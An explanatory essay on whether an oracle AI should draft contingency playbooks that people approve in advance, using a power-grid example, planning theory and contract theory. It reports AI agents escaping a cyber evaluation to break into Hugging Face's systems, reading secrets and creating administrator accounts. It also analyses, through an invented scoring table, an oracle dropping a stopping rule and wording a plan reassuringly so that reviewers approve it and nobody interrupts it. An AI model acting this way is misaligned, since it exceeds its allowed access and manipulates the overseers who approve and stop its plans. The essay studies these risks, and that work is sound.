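# Contingency plans drafted by an oracle AI and approved in advance

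## The proposal and the delay it is meant to remove

In the literature on advanced AI, an oracle is a system that answers questions and takes no other action. The people who consult it make the decisions, which takes time because someone has to ask the question, understand the answer, agree to act on it and pass on the order. Some threats don't leave enough time for this. One proposed remedy is to do the slow work before a threat arises. The oracle drafts a playbook, a set of if-then response plans, which people study and approve. A simple mechanism then carries out each response as soon as its trigger, an observable condition, is met.

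### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the usual vocabulary in chapter 10 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group post, summarizes the chapter. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another. A sovereign acts in the world on an open-ended mandate, possibly with very long-range objectives. If intruders got into the control systems of a power grid, an oracle would, if asked, describe which lines to disconnect. A genie would disconnect them on command and then stop. A sovereign charged with keeping the power on would disconnect them without being asked. The terms also apply to mundane systems. A pocket calculator is a narrow oracle, and an AI that did an office job without waiting for commands would be a sovereign.

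Two years before the book, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom defined an oracle in *Thinking inside the box* (2012) as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. Even an answer changes the world once somebody acts on it. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

The argument that an oracle is safer is that a bad answer does no harm until a person follows it, and that person can refuse. An oracle also needs very little contact with the outside world, which makes it easier to confine. Bostrom used this point against genies, arguing that anyone who wants to confine a genie tightly might do better to give it less access and ask for blueprints instead of actions. An oracle that supplies such blueprints for people to adopt or reject is called a planning oracle.

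Some writers disputed the distinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk whom the same post quotes, replied that a system needs goals even to decide how to think about a question, so a system that is "just answering" still pursues goals. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Oracle* classes oracles as a subtype of genies. Bostrom himself thought the safety ranking of the three types was less obvious than it looks.

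Requiring a person to review an AI's decisions before it acts adds safety but also delay. *Superintelligence 15* notes that a daily check-in would barely slow a machine that does an enormous number of tasks in between, while requiring a person to understand every decision fully before the machine went ahead would slow it drastically. The delay matters in cyber conflict because, according to the think-tank report *Tipping the Scales* (2025), future AI systems could run whole cyberattacks at machine speed with no human involvement, which would undermine people's ability to de-escalate.

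### Where the time goes

With an oracle on call, responding to a threat takes six steps. A person or machine detects the threat, an operator queries the oracle, people work out what its answer means and whether they believe it, and someone with the authority to do so decides how to respond. The order then goes to the executor, the person or machine that must act on it, and the executor carries it out. The decision latency is the time between detecting a threat and authorizing a response. It covers the query, the interpretation and the decision, and the oracle's computing time may be the smallest part of it.

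With a playbook, the only steps left when an event occurs are to detect it, match it to a trigger and execute the plan. People have already queried the oracle, understood its answer and decided what to do, perhaps months earlier, and the executor already has the order.

Whether this helps depends on the response window, the time from the start of a threat until a response no longer does any good. Write *W* for the window, and *d*, *q*, *u*, *c*, *t* and *e* for the times taken to detect, query, understand, decide (choose), transmit and execute. Let *m* be the time to match the trigger. The playbook makes the difference between a response in time and one too late only if

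*d* + *m* + *e* < *W* < *d* + *q* + *u* + *c* + *t* + *e*

The automatic response also comes too late if the window for acting is shorter than the time that response takes. If the window is long enough for people to consult the oracle live and decide, they could do that and keep the decision in their own hands.

### A playbook for a power grid

Suppose a grid operator's playbook contains this order: if twenty or more substations report the same intrusion within a minute, split the network into isolated parts so that the intruder cannot spread between them. The times below are invented.

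| Step | Oracle consulted live | Playbook |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the intrusion | 3 min | 3 min |
| Query the oracle | 4 min | none |
| Understand its answer | 15 min | none |
| Decide | 20 min | none |
| Transmit the order | 5 min | none |
| Match the trigger | none | 1 min |
| Execute the split | 2 min | 2 min |
| Total | 49 min | 6 min |

So the playbook helps against attacks with a response window between 6 and 49 minutes. If the intruder needs only four minutes to do the damage, the network splits too late to prevent it. If the intruder needs two hours, the operator has time to ask, think and decide, and the playbook mostly adds the risk that the trigger fires when there is no attack.

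Preparation alone accounts for 18 of the 43 minutes saved. If the operator keeps the approved plan in a drawer but still requires the duty manager to say yes on the day, the querying and understanding steps are no longer needed, finding the right page takes a minute, and the total is 31 minutes. Letting the mechanism act without a fresh order saves the other 25 minutes. This second saving is the one that needs defending, because it removes the person from the decision.

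The 20-minute decision time also applies only during the day. If the manager is asleep and the decision takes 90 minutes, the live chain takes 119 minutes, while the playbook still takes 6. I suspect much of the practical appeal of standing orders comes from nights like this, more than from the average case.

Advance approval does not shorten the detection time *d*, which appears on both sides of the condition. If the substations' sensors take three hours to detect the intruder instead of three minutes, the live chain takes 226 minutes and the playbook takes 183. The playbook still saves 43 minutes, but against an attack with a 40-minute window, the automatic split comes more than two hours too late. The operator could lower the trigger to five substations and perhaps catch an attack sooner, but would also get more false alarms. That would change what the operator counts as detection, and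 it would help a live decision just as much.

### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

A real case shows how uneven the delays can be. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models got out of an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for material that would help them with the test. The dates below come from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and a technical report that OpenAI published later.

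| Date (2026) | Event | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's staff to the evaluation; the on-call responders advise that it need not stop | OpenAI |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have compromised an internal service and takes it offline | OpenAI |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes cyber evaluations | OpenAI |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet | OpenAI |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems | OpenAI |
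| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, attacker unknown | Hugging Face |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI starts the investigation | OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and informs Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its models' part in it | OpenAI |

In Hugging Face's fuller reconstruction, excerpted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the first recovered action was on 9 July at 02:28 UTC and the last was on 13 July at 14:14. The attacker spent roughly two and a half days of that period inside the company's own infrastructure. The last action came after the security team had cut network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). In its disclosure, posted on Thursday 16 July, the company said only that it had discovered the intrusion "earlier this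 week", which points to about the 13th.

Some of those two and a half days were avoidable. ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026) reports that monitoring software had linked the warning signs but failed to rate them as critical, so nobody on call was paged. In noze's reading of the same reconstruction, the software hadn't linked the signs, but in both accounts the alert's severity stayed too low. A standing order to cut access could have avoided that wait, but only if the signals themselves triggered it. An order that depended on a critical alert would have been delayed too. The intrusion had also spread over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages a responder within minutes on any day.

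The longest delay at OpenAI was in detecting the attack. The agents first extracted data from a Hugging Face production machine on 11 July at 04:38 UTC. The alert that set off OpenAI's investigation came on 19 July at 12:03, more than eight days later and nearly six days after the attack had ended. A playbook that acted one second after that alert would not have reduced the harm to Hugging Face. OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since deployed, in which software reads the models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. This is the company's own estimate, made in hindsight, but if it is right, even a slow series of human decisions could have been completed before the breach.

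Advance approval would more plausibly have helped in the hours after the 19 July alert. At 14:43 UTC, two hours and forty minutes after the alert, agents were reading 956 stored secrets from OpenAI's own systems, and at 16:48 one of them created a new administrator account. OpenAI's responders were removing such accounts in the first hours of 20 July. A pre-approved order to immediately suspend every evaluation that could reach the affected service might have prevented much of this. But staff traced the alert to the evaluation only later, so the order would have had to suspend many unrelated evaluations on suspicion.

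The 27 June alert is the best example of how a playbook could do more than save time. Detection worked, and responders traced the alert to an evaluation, but they advised that the run did not need to stop. The break-in at Hugging Face happened two weeks later. A standing order to pause any evaluation caught probing the internal network would have changed that advice. But I would not assume that a pause in June would have prevented the July break-in, because a pause is eventually lifted, and whoever lifts it needs to have understood what went wrong. When OpenAI found a serious compromise on 5 July, it took the affected service offline the same day, and the cyber evaluations were running again two days later.

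OpenAI has since adopted something close to a playbook. It aims for its monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the teams paged cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive, the company expects them to pause the activity. It is also building software to end an evaluation when nobody answers the page. Responders still judge whether a flag is false, but the company has decided in advance that they should pause if unsure. In June, responders relied on their own judgment and let the run continue.

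A standing order to act would have done little to help with attribution. OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face about the incident as a worried customer. Its own report dates this to 17 July, while *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk the company gave, dates it to 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI wrote again to get some exposed credentials revoked, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked two of them in response to the attack. The two companies then compared evidence and found that it matched, and OpenAI went public the next day. An agreement to share such evidence early might have shortened this process, but there was no single observable condition that a machine could have used as a trigger.

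An oracle can also cause delay by refusing a query. When Hugging Face's analysts began work on the attack logs, they turned to commercial AI models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because the material looked like an attack. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The analysts switched to GLM-5.2, which they could run on their own machines, and by their account did in hours what would usually take days. Hugging Face now advises defenders to have such a model vetted and ready before an incident. In the terms of the grid example, the query step failed on the day, and the remedy was to prepare in advance, as with a plan kept in a drawer, without giving a machine any authority.

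### The parts of the scheme

The scheme has six parts, and each can fail separately. In the grid playbook, the plan is the text that pairs an intrusion with a response, and the drafter is the oracle that wrote it. The approver is whoever at the grid company, or above it, read the plan and agreed to be bound by it. The trigger is the count of twenty substations in a minute. The authority is the permission that lets the control-room software open the breakers without further approval. The response is splitting the network, including whatever is needed to rejoin it.

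## What a conditional plan contains and how many cases it can cover

The grid operator's standing order to split the network lacks the detail a machine needs to carry it out. It doesn't specify which lines to cut, how much disruption the operator will accept, when the mechanism must stop or who reconnects the network. The drafter has to add these details before anyone can sensibly approve the order.

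### The fields of an entry

An entry in a playbook needs at least six fields. The table fills them in for the grid, with invented values.

| Field | What it settles | Grid example |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The observable condition that starts the response | Twenty or more of the forty monitored substations report the same intrusion within 60 seconds |
| Response | The exact actions, in order | Open the twelve listed breakers on the lines between regions, leaving four separate networks |
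| Limits on scale and targets | What the mechanism may never do | Touch no breaker off the list; cut off no more than 5% of customers; split at most once in 24 hours |
| Stopping rule | When the mechanism must halt or hand over | Halt if the frequency in any part leaves its safe range; after the split, wait for the duty manager |
| Expiry date | When the approval lapses | 31 March 2027, or earlier if the operator changes the sensors or the layout of the network |
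| Named owner | Who answers for the entry and may withdraw it | The head of network operations |

Engineers call this split islanding, and Stockton (2026), in *Weathering the Storm*, treats it as a defence against cascading blackouts. Each island has to balance its own generation and demand from the moment it separates, and operators have to synchronise the islands before reconnecting them. The stopping rule in the table therefore hands control to a person, because a timer that closed the breakers an hour later could damage equipment.

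The limits cap the damage from a false alarm, even if nobody finds out why the trigger fired. They also give the approver something definite to agree to. An approver can judge whether the company could tolerate cutting off 5% of its customers, even without being able to tell whether the twelve breakers are the best choice.

Cybersecurity teams already have formats for such entries. *CACAO Security Playbooks Version 2.0* (2023), from the standards body OASIS, specifies a format for playbooks that software can read. An organization can sign a playbook digitally, which lets the executor check that nobody has altered it since. A related format, the *stix2.1 coa playbook extension*, has fields for the start and end of a playbook's validity and for its creator. All three are optional, which is reasonable for a document that an analyst will read before acting. An operator whose software acts without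 a fresh order would need to make the expiry date compulsory. Each entry would also need a named owner, because if an oracle drafted it, the creator field would not identify a person accountable for it.

### Planning without full knowledge

Computer scientists call the drafting of such plans contingent planning. It grew out of classical planning, in which a program takes a description of the world, a goal and a list of possible actions, and returns a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Pryor and Collins, in *Planning for Contingencies* (1996), list three assumptions that make this possible: the planner knows the starting conditions completely, every action has a predictable outcome, and only the planner's own actions change the world. Under these assumptions, a plan needs no conditional steps. Researchers adopted them because they simplify the work and allow proofs that an algorithm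 is correct.

Pryor and Collins's planner, Cassandra, drops the first two assumptions. In one of their examples, a driver is going to Evanston, near Chicago. Western Avenue is quicker but may have heavy traffic, while Ashland Avenue is slower but always passable. Cassandra can start with a plan to take Western. It finds that this plan works only if traffic is light, so it adds a decision step, makes a second copy of the goal for heavy traffic, and plans a route for that case too. The driver needs to know the traffic to make the decision, so Cassandra also adds the steps of driving to the corner of Western and Belmont and looking. Labels on each step mark the cases in which the driver should carry it out.

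Cassandra treats finding out and deciding as separate steps, both of which must be possible. The same applies to a playbook, where the entry "If the intruder intends to cause a blackout, split the network" is useless if no sensor can detect the intention. Sometimes a plan can work without the missing information. In a standard puzzle, one of two packages contains a bomb, dunking the bomb in water disarms it, and nothing reveals which package it is in. An extended version of Cassandra solves this with a plan to dunk both packages. Similarly, a grid operator who cannot tell which of two control servers an intruder holds could disconnect both, provided the network can run without them.

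Cassandra needs a list of every source of uncertainty and every possible outcome, and its plans may fail if the list leaves something out. It also keeps the third assumption, that nothing changes except through the plan's own actions, which is a poor fit for a playbook against attackers because they change things too. A drafter can partly get round this by treating the attack as an unknown starting condition, with one branch for an intruder already in the northern control centre and another for one already in the southern. But the plan doesn't cover an intruder who watches the network split and then changes tactics. Pryor and Collins reported that their program was too slow for practical use and doubted that trying to build one plan for all circumstances would be productive.

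The program is slow because the planning problem itself is hard. *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability* (Rintanen, 2004) completed a set of results on how hard it is to determine whether a plan exists that is certain to reach a goal. In the table, "complete" means that the problem is as hard as any that a computer can solve within the resources in the last column.

| What the planner and executor can know | Difficulty | Resources in the worst case |
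|---|---|---|
| The start and the effect of every action | PSPACE-complete | Memory that grows as a power of the problem's size |
| The current state, but not how actions will turn out | EXP-complete | Time that grows exponentially |
| Neither, and the executor observes nothing | EXPSPACE-complete | Memory that grows exponentially |
| Part of the current state | 2-EXP-complete | Time that grows as an exponential of an exponential |

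A power grid under attack belongs in the bottom row. The operator sees some of what is happening and has to allow for every state of the network that fits the sensor readings. Ten yes-or-no facts about the network give 1,024 possible states, so there are 2^1024 different sets of states the operator might have to consider, a number with 309 digits.

These are worst cases. Real networks have regularities that a good planner can exploit, and an oracle may well find an excellent plan for a particular grid. But the bottom row rules out a general method that is always quick, however capable the oracle is. Rintanen's result applies to plans that are certain to succeed. If a plan only has to succeed with some minimum probability, the general problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every instance. Limiting how long the plan may run makes the problem decidable again, and a playbook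 entry with a stopping rule can have such a limit.

### Counting the branches

Even if the oracle solves the planning problem and produces a complete plan, people still have to approve it. If the executor can distinguish *k* observations at each of *n* steps, the plan has *k*ⁿ branches. With ten possible observations at each of five steps, that is 100,000 branches. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each would need about 16,700 hours, or roughly eight working years, and a sixth step would raise that to more than eighty years. Eighty reviewers could finish the five-step plan in five or six weeks, but each would read only a small part of it.

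In *Universal Planning* (1989), Ginsberg used a similar count to argue against universal plans, which are tables that give a machine an action to take immediately in every possible situation. A machine with *n* independent yes-or-no sensors can face 2ⁿ situations. Even if a table only specifies whether to act, there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ possible tables. There are far fewer small circuits than tables, so a typical table needs a circuit whose size grows roughly as 2ⁿ. Ginsberg concluded that a machine has to do some reasoning between observing its situation and acting.

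This argument's weak point is that it concerns only typical tables. Most of those tables are random and nobody would want them, and a useful one may have enough structure to fit in a small space. Chapman's *Penguins Can Make Cake* (1989) describes a program, Blockhead, that efficiently solves a block-stacking problem Ginsberg had presented as infeasible for such tables. Schoppers's *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (1989) argues that storing reactions for whole classes of situations is a fair exchange of memory for speed.

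*On the Size of Reactive Plans* (Jonsson and Bäckström, 1996) formalizes the dispute. It proves that a universal plan cannot in general be small, fast and complete at once, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. A plan is complete if it reaches the goal from every situation in which the goal is reachable. Completeness is easy to achieve if the plan can be large or slow. A huge table can cover every case and give quick answers, while a small program that works out each answer afresh can cover every case but may take very long.

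The second of those programs is essentially an oracle run on demand, so it has the delay that the playbook was meant to remove. The gigantic table is fast enough, but nobody could review it. A playbook that is quick to execute and short enough to read therefore has to leave out some cases or treat different cases alike.

### What grouping loses

Treating cases alike greatly reduces the number a plan must list separately. The survey *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) describes the basic method, in which a description that specifies only some facts about the world covers every state where those facts hold. If twenty yes-or-no facts matter, an entry that specifies five of them covers 32,768 states, and 32 such entries, one for each combination of those five facts, cover every state.

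The grid trigger covers even more cases. Forty substations that each report an intrusion or don't can produce about 1.1 trillion different patterns. In some 619 billion of these, twenty or more substations report an intrusion, and the plan gives them all the same response in an entry a reviewer can read in a minute.

The drawback of grouping is that one response has to suit every pattern in the group. Twenty alarms spread across the country and twenty in a single city both lead to the same four-way split, although disconnecting the city might contain the second attack with much less disruption. The drafter can separate these cases by adding a question about whether the alarms all come from one region, but every yes-or-no question that applies to all the entries doubles their number. Ten such questions turn one entry into 1,024, which would take 171 hours to read at the same ten minutes each.

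Grouping can also hide bad cases. If the split is right for almost every pattern in the group but disastrous for a few, a reviewer who pictures a typical attack will approve it. The limits in the entry are partly a defence against this, because they apply to every pattern.

### Precise conditions and open terms

The trigger "twenty or more" is precise, so a machine can evaluate it quickly and an auditor can later check whether it did so correctly. But the trigger does nothing when nineteen substations report an intrusion, or when the attacker reaches the breakers through a contractor's maintenance system that has no sensors. The more exact the condition, the more the operator depends on having predicted the attack correctly.

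The alternative is an open term. "If the network is under serious attack, take the measures needed to protect it" covers the nineteen substations, the contractor's system and attacks that nobody has thought of yet. But what counts as serious can be decided only when the plan is used. If the duty manager decides, much of the delay returns. If software decides, the response stays fast, but the approver has agreed to the software's judgment without knowing what it will be.

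US law on grid emergencies uses open-ended terms and names the officials who interpret them. The Secretary of Energy may order emergency measures after the President declares a grid security emergency, which could arise from a physical attack, a cyberattack, an electromagnetic pulse or a geomagnetic storm (Federal Register, 2018). The eCFR, the online code of federal regulations, defines emergency measures as whatever the Secretary judges necessary to keep critical parts of the grid reliable or to make them reliable again. The President and the Secretary must therefore each make a decision before any measures begin. *Resilience for Grid Security Emergencies* (Stockton, 2018) considers how power companies and the Department of Energy could develop such orders together in advance. This saves drafting time during an emergency and leaves the judgment with the officials.

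An entry can also combine precise and loose terms. The operator might use a precise trigger for the automatic split and a loose one, such as "any unexplained loss of control", for waking the duty manager. A false alarm from the loose trigger only disturbs the manager's sleep, so the operator can tolerate frequent ones.

### Who decides where the plan gives no instruction

Economists and lawyers have studied this choice for decades because it also arises in contracts. A complete contract would specify what each party must do in every possible state of the world. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) lists the reasons nobody writes one. People cannot foresee every circumstance, drafting takes effort, and a court may not be able to verify that a condition has occurred. Even a contract that looks complete, such as one to deliver a hundred pounds of peas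 next Tuesday for $200, doesn't specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.

They compare contracts with the reward functions that designers use to specify what an AI system should do, and conclude that designers should expect to get these functions wrong routinely. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about language models, arguing that there are too many possible outcomes to specify. A playbook consists of explicit conditions and duties, so it is closer to a contract than a reward function is, and all three of the reasons above apply to it.

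Since gaps are unavoidable, someone needs the authority to fill them. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart (1986), and Hart and John Moore (1988), built a theory of ownership on this point, in which the owner of an asset decides what happens to it wherever the contract does not. In their models, the parties do best together when the owner is the one who makes the more important decisions that no contract can specify, because ownership gives that party a reason to make them well.

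In the grid example, the gap is any event that matches no entry. If the mechanism responds by doing nothing and paging the owner, the owner holds the remaining power. If it applies the closest matching entry, that power lies with whoever defined "closest", probably a programmer the approvers don't know. If it queries the oracle and carries out the answer, the power goes to the oracle, which is then doing more than answering questions. A playbook could contain fifty carefully approved entries and still hand over most of the control through a single default line, so the default deserves more of the approver's attention than any one entry.

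Naming an owner does not guarantee that the owner makes the decision. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on a model by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole that separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the capacity to get one's choice implemented. A head of network operations who is awake at 3 a.m. but can make sense of the alarms only by asking the oracle still has formal authority. Much of the real authority has moved to the oracle without any change to the playbook.

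The drafter of a conditional plan has to write down much that a contract between people could leave out. A worker who agrees to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase in the way, even though the agreement never mentioned vases. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield attribute this to implied terms, which the worker takes from law, custom and the expectation of blame. The grid's control software has no such background. If a repair crew were relying on one of the twelve breakers for its temporary supply, a human operator would probably stop and telephone, but the software would open the breaker. A more sophisticated executor might supply the missing common sense, but it would then be exercising its own judgment, and the scheme's appeal was that a simple mechanism could carry out the plan.

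### How plans go stale

An entry that was right when the operator approved it may become wrong later. A software update can make the sensors report a harmless scan as an intrusion. If a new line is built between two regions, opening the listed breakers may no longer separate them. An attacker who learns the threshold can stay below it by stopping at nineteen substations. A digital signature shows only that the text hasn't changed, so it doesn't protect against any of these problems.

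In contract theory, parties sometimes leave a contract incomplete on purpose because they expect to learn more and plan to renegotiate. An operator can likewise approve a short playbook for six months and revise it after some exercises and real alarms. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that the original contract sets the terms on which the parties bargain over a new one. In a company, the existing playbook entry becomes the default, and whoever wants to change it has to justify the change.

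Every revision also needs fresh approval, because the old approval doesn't cover what the machine will now do. This limits the size of the playbook. If reviewers can approve *r* entries a year and each approval lasts *L* years, they can keep at most *r* × *L* entries in force. One full-time reviewer who spends ten minutes on each entry can approve 12,000 a year, so if approvals last six months, the limit is 6,000. If a proper review takes a whole day, including a simulation and a talk with the engineers, the limit is about 125. At the faster rate, that reviewer would need about eight years to approve the plan with 100,000 branches, and most of the approvals would expire before the review was finished.

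Longer approval periods let a plan cover more cases but leave more outdated entries in force. With shorter periods, an entry's approval can expire before a late review is finished, and the operator must then either suspend the entry or extend it without review. Suspension is the safer default for a response as drastic as splitting a network, since people can still make the decision when the situation arises.

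### Covering only the fast and severe cases

Much of the difficulty so far comes from trying to cover every situation, which a playbook doesn't have to do. Ginsberg objected to computing a response to every situation in advance, but he said he would not argue against planning for all the reasonably likely contingencies, or even the vaguely likely ones. For the grid, an attack needs an entry only if the response window is between 6 and 49 minutes and a late response would cause severe harm. Perhaps a dozen attacks meet both conditions. If each entry takes a full day to review, one reviewer could go through all of them twice a year in under five weeks of work in total.

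NASA researchers chose small plans for similar reasons. In *Optimal Limited Contingency Planning*, Meuleau and Smith (2012) wanted daily plans for a Mars rover that scientists and mission staff could understand, modify and simulate in the time available. Their algorithm finds the best plan with no more than a set number of branch points. It works out where splitting the plan on an observation would gain the most, and sometimes the best choice is not to branch at all.

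The shape of the plan matters as much as the number of branch points. One variant has a single main line of actions with side branches that never branch again. With five branch points and ten observations at each, such a plan has 46 endings instead of 100,000, and a reviewer could read them all in under eight hours. However, once events leave the main line, the executor follows a fixed sequence regardless of what it observes. This matters little for a response that lasts two minutes, like opening breakers, but would matter a lot for one that runs for days.

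So the reply deals fairly well with the number of cases, but less well with how to choose the dozen. Unlike a Martian hillside, an attacker may deliberately look for a situation that the planners left out, and the playbook doesn't help against an attack that is fast, severe and unforeseen. The operator is then no worse off than with an oracle on call, provided it has kept the staff and habits needed to use one.

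Planning during execution can handle some of the cases a plan leaves out. *Replanning in Domains with Partial Information and Sensing Actions* (2014) uses this approach because complete contingent plans can be too large for practical problems. The playbook's last entry could therefore cover everything that matches no other entry, with a mild and easily reversed response. For example, it could block remote logins for half an hour while the mechanism pages the owner and staff query the oracle. If the block slows the attacker, it lengthens the response window and may give people time to decide what to do.

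## How an oracle drafts the plan and what its training rewards

In this scheme, the oracle writes the grid operator's dozen entries. What it writes depends on how it searches for plans and which answers its designers reward. If they reward it based on what happens after people read the plan, it can gain from wording that wins approval, but it has little reason to write a plan that works if its reward doesn't depend on what happens afterwards.

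### Scoring actions and reporting the best one

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, sketched a simple planning oracle in an email of 18 May 2011 to the programmer Jaan Tallinn. In their correspondence, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), it takes up a few lines of pseudocode, which amount to four steps:

1. Turn the user's request into a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number.
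2. Take each action on a fixed list and predict its outcome from a fixed body of data.
3. Score each outcome and remember the action with the highest score.
4. Report that action to the user, broken into its parts, with predictions of what would follow at different times.

Karnofsky compared the program to Google Maps, which ranks routes and displays the best one but doesn't drive the car. If a grid operator asked how to contain an intruder with the least disruption to customers, the program would predict the result of opening each possible set of breakers and display the best set. To turn it into an agent, a programmer would replace step 4 with a command to carry out the action.

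Karnofsky developed the idea in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, an AI safety research group. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a forum post, reprints the argument. Karnofsky called such a program a tool and argued that it has no reason to trick anyone. It may misunderstand a question and rank the wrong action first, but its instructions don't give it the goal of getting the user to follow its advice. The user can also look at the predictions behind the recommendation, change the request and run the program again.

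Tallinn asked whether a programmer could easily turn this oracle into a genie or a sovereign by adding a main loop that kept querying the predictor and acting on its answers. In his example, the loop repeatedly asked which data packets to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky replied that this would probably work. The executor of a playbook is more limited than Tallinn's loop because it carries out text that people approved earlier and doesn't consult the oracle again. It loses that limit if the playbook's default for an unlisted event is to query the oracle and obey.

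Neither man thought the oracle would be safe regardless of who used it. Karnofsky called it enormously dangerous because it would help its users get whatever they wanted, and he expected it to be safe only with well-meaning users who accepted checks from other people. His argument is therefore a reason not to expect the oracle to deceive people, but an operator could still cause harm by asking for the wrong thing.

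### What the pseudocode leaves out

Karnofsky believed that only the prediction function had to exceed what people and computers could already do. Yudkowsky disagreed in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). He listed four components that nobody had explained how to build: one to understand what the user wants, one to model the world, one to search for plans and one to explain the result.

The search is a problem because step 2 runs through every action on the list. If the grid has sixty lines that a breaker can open, there are about 1.4 trillion ways to choose twelve of them, and a simulator that tested a thousand a second would need 44 years. Route planners examine promising routes first, and some of the faster methods guarantee only that the route's length is within a known factor of the shortest possible. Yudkowsky's harder example was the Rubik's Cube. Proving that some position needs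 at least 20 moves took 15 years, and finding a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer took another 15. Even then, nobody could compute the shortest solution for every position. A planning oracle would likewise report a good plan that its search happened to find, and another oracle with the same goal might recommend different breakers.

Explaining a plan can be just as hard. When the chess computer Deep Blue chose a pawn move, its reason was a tree of billions of possible continuations. Designers might score the oracle on how well people understand its plans, but it would then choose explanations for their effect on people. In an example Yudkowsky adapted from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the oracle answers that death is certain and near. The patient commits suicide, so the forecast comes true and the disease is gone at no cost. If the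 designers score the outcome instead of the explanation's accuracy, a false statement that leads to a good outcome scores well. If they score happiness, the oracle can raise its score by persuading the patient to take drugs.

These failures can occur only if the score counts the person's reaction to the explanation. Karnofsky's steps 2 and 3 score only the action, so the failures arise at step 4, where the program has to choose among many possible explanations of the same plan. An engineer could narrow that choice with a fixed form that lists the breakers, the number of customers cut off and the predicted frequency in each island, but the form would omit anything the engineer hadn't thought to ask for. Language models now accept requests and explain their answers in ordinary English, so two of Yudkowsky's four components look less mysterious than they did in 2012, though a fluent explanation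 can still be wrong about why a plan works.

Karnofsky also expected advanced AI to work as a tool by default, since most software does. Yudkowsky replied that a computer doesn't ask permission before it reallocates memory, and that a car's stability control doesn't display a suggestion during a skid. Such systems act alone because asking a person isn't worth the trouble. They resemble a playbook in that engineers set the rules in advance and the machine applies them. But a carmaker can test its rule on thousands of real skids, while a grid operator may never see the attack that a playbook entry covers.

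### Plans that people accept and cannot stop

Armstrong argued in *Tools versus agents* that even an oracle with no wishes of its own may favour harmful plans. He assumed a superintelligent system that ranks plans by how well they achieve a goal. People abandon a plan when it starts to look wrong, so a plan that looks wrong early achieves little and ranks low. His example was a plan to kill everyone by killing named people one at a time. An agent could start carrying out this plan itself, but an oracle would not propose it, because the people following its instructions would become suspicious after the first victims and stop. The top-ranked plans would be ones that people never want to stop, or want to stop only when it is too late.

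The oracle is also a resource for carrying out a plan. A plan may well achieve more if it has people return to the oracle for advice at every stage, or if it gives the oracle more freedom to act. In a grid playbook, the result might be entries so intricate that only the oracle could revise them.

A calculation with invented figures shows how such a ranking could shape a playbook. Suppose the oracle scores each draft by the overall chance that it stops an attack, allowing for the possibility that reviewers reject it or the duty manager interrupts it.

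| Draft entry | Reviewers approve | Nobody interrupts | Works if completed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split the network, with a stopping rule | 90% | 60% | 90% | 49% |
| Split the network, no stopping rule | 60% | 100% | 90% | 54% |
| Same split, no stopping rule, described as "a brief isolation" | 90% | 100% | 90% | 81% |

The stopping rule lowers the score because the goal counts only stopped attacks. If the goal also counted the equipment that a bad split would wreck, the rule might raise the score. The reassuring description would still raise it, because an entry can't stop any attacks if reviewers reject it.

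Wording matters this much because an efficient plan may be a long series of commands whose purpose no reviewer can see. Armstrong thought that writing a good summary was almost the whole problem. If designers define a good summary as one that people will later agree was good, the top plan might be one that changes people's minds. Asking people to compare summaries wouldn't fix this, because they don't know the plans being summarized. Armstrong accepted that training on toy problems and spot checks would help, but he didn't trust them for plans with enormous effects.

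His argument works only if the score depends on how people respond to the plan. A reader of the post replied that a tool doesn't try to bring about a high score and only reports which plans have one. If the oracle's score assumes that reviewers approve the entry and that nobody interrupts it, all three drafts in the table score 90%. Adding reassuring words or leaving out the stopping rule then doesn't raise the score.

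That assumption is hard to build in because a good plan depends on predicting some human reactions, such as how quickly the duty manager will reconnect the islands and whether a repair crew will be working on a line. The designers would have to include the reactions of people who carry out the plan but exclude those of people who approve it, and in a small company these may be the same people.

Another reader observed that Karnofsky had probably imagined an oracle that was much weaker than Armstrong's and whose reasoning people could inspect. Engineers who could follow that reasoning might notice that the oracle had removed a draft's stopping rule to prevent interruptions. Readers disagreed about how easy real systems are to inspect. One cited spam filters, whose method engineers understand even though they can't interpret the individual numbers inside. Another replied that most methods beyond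 the simplest produce results that are harder to follow than a basic spam filter's. Open reasoning helps only if reviewers have the time and skill to read it.

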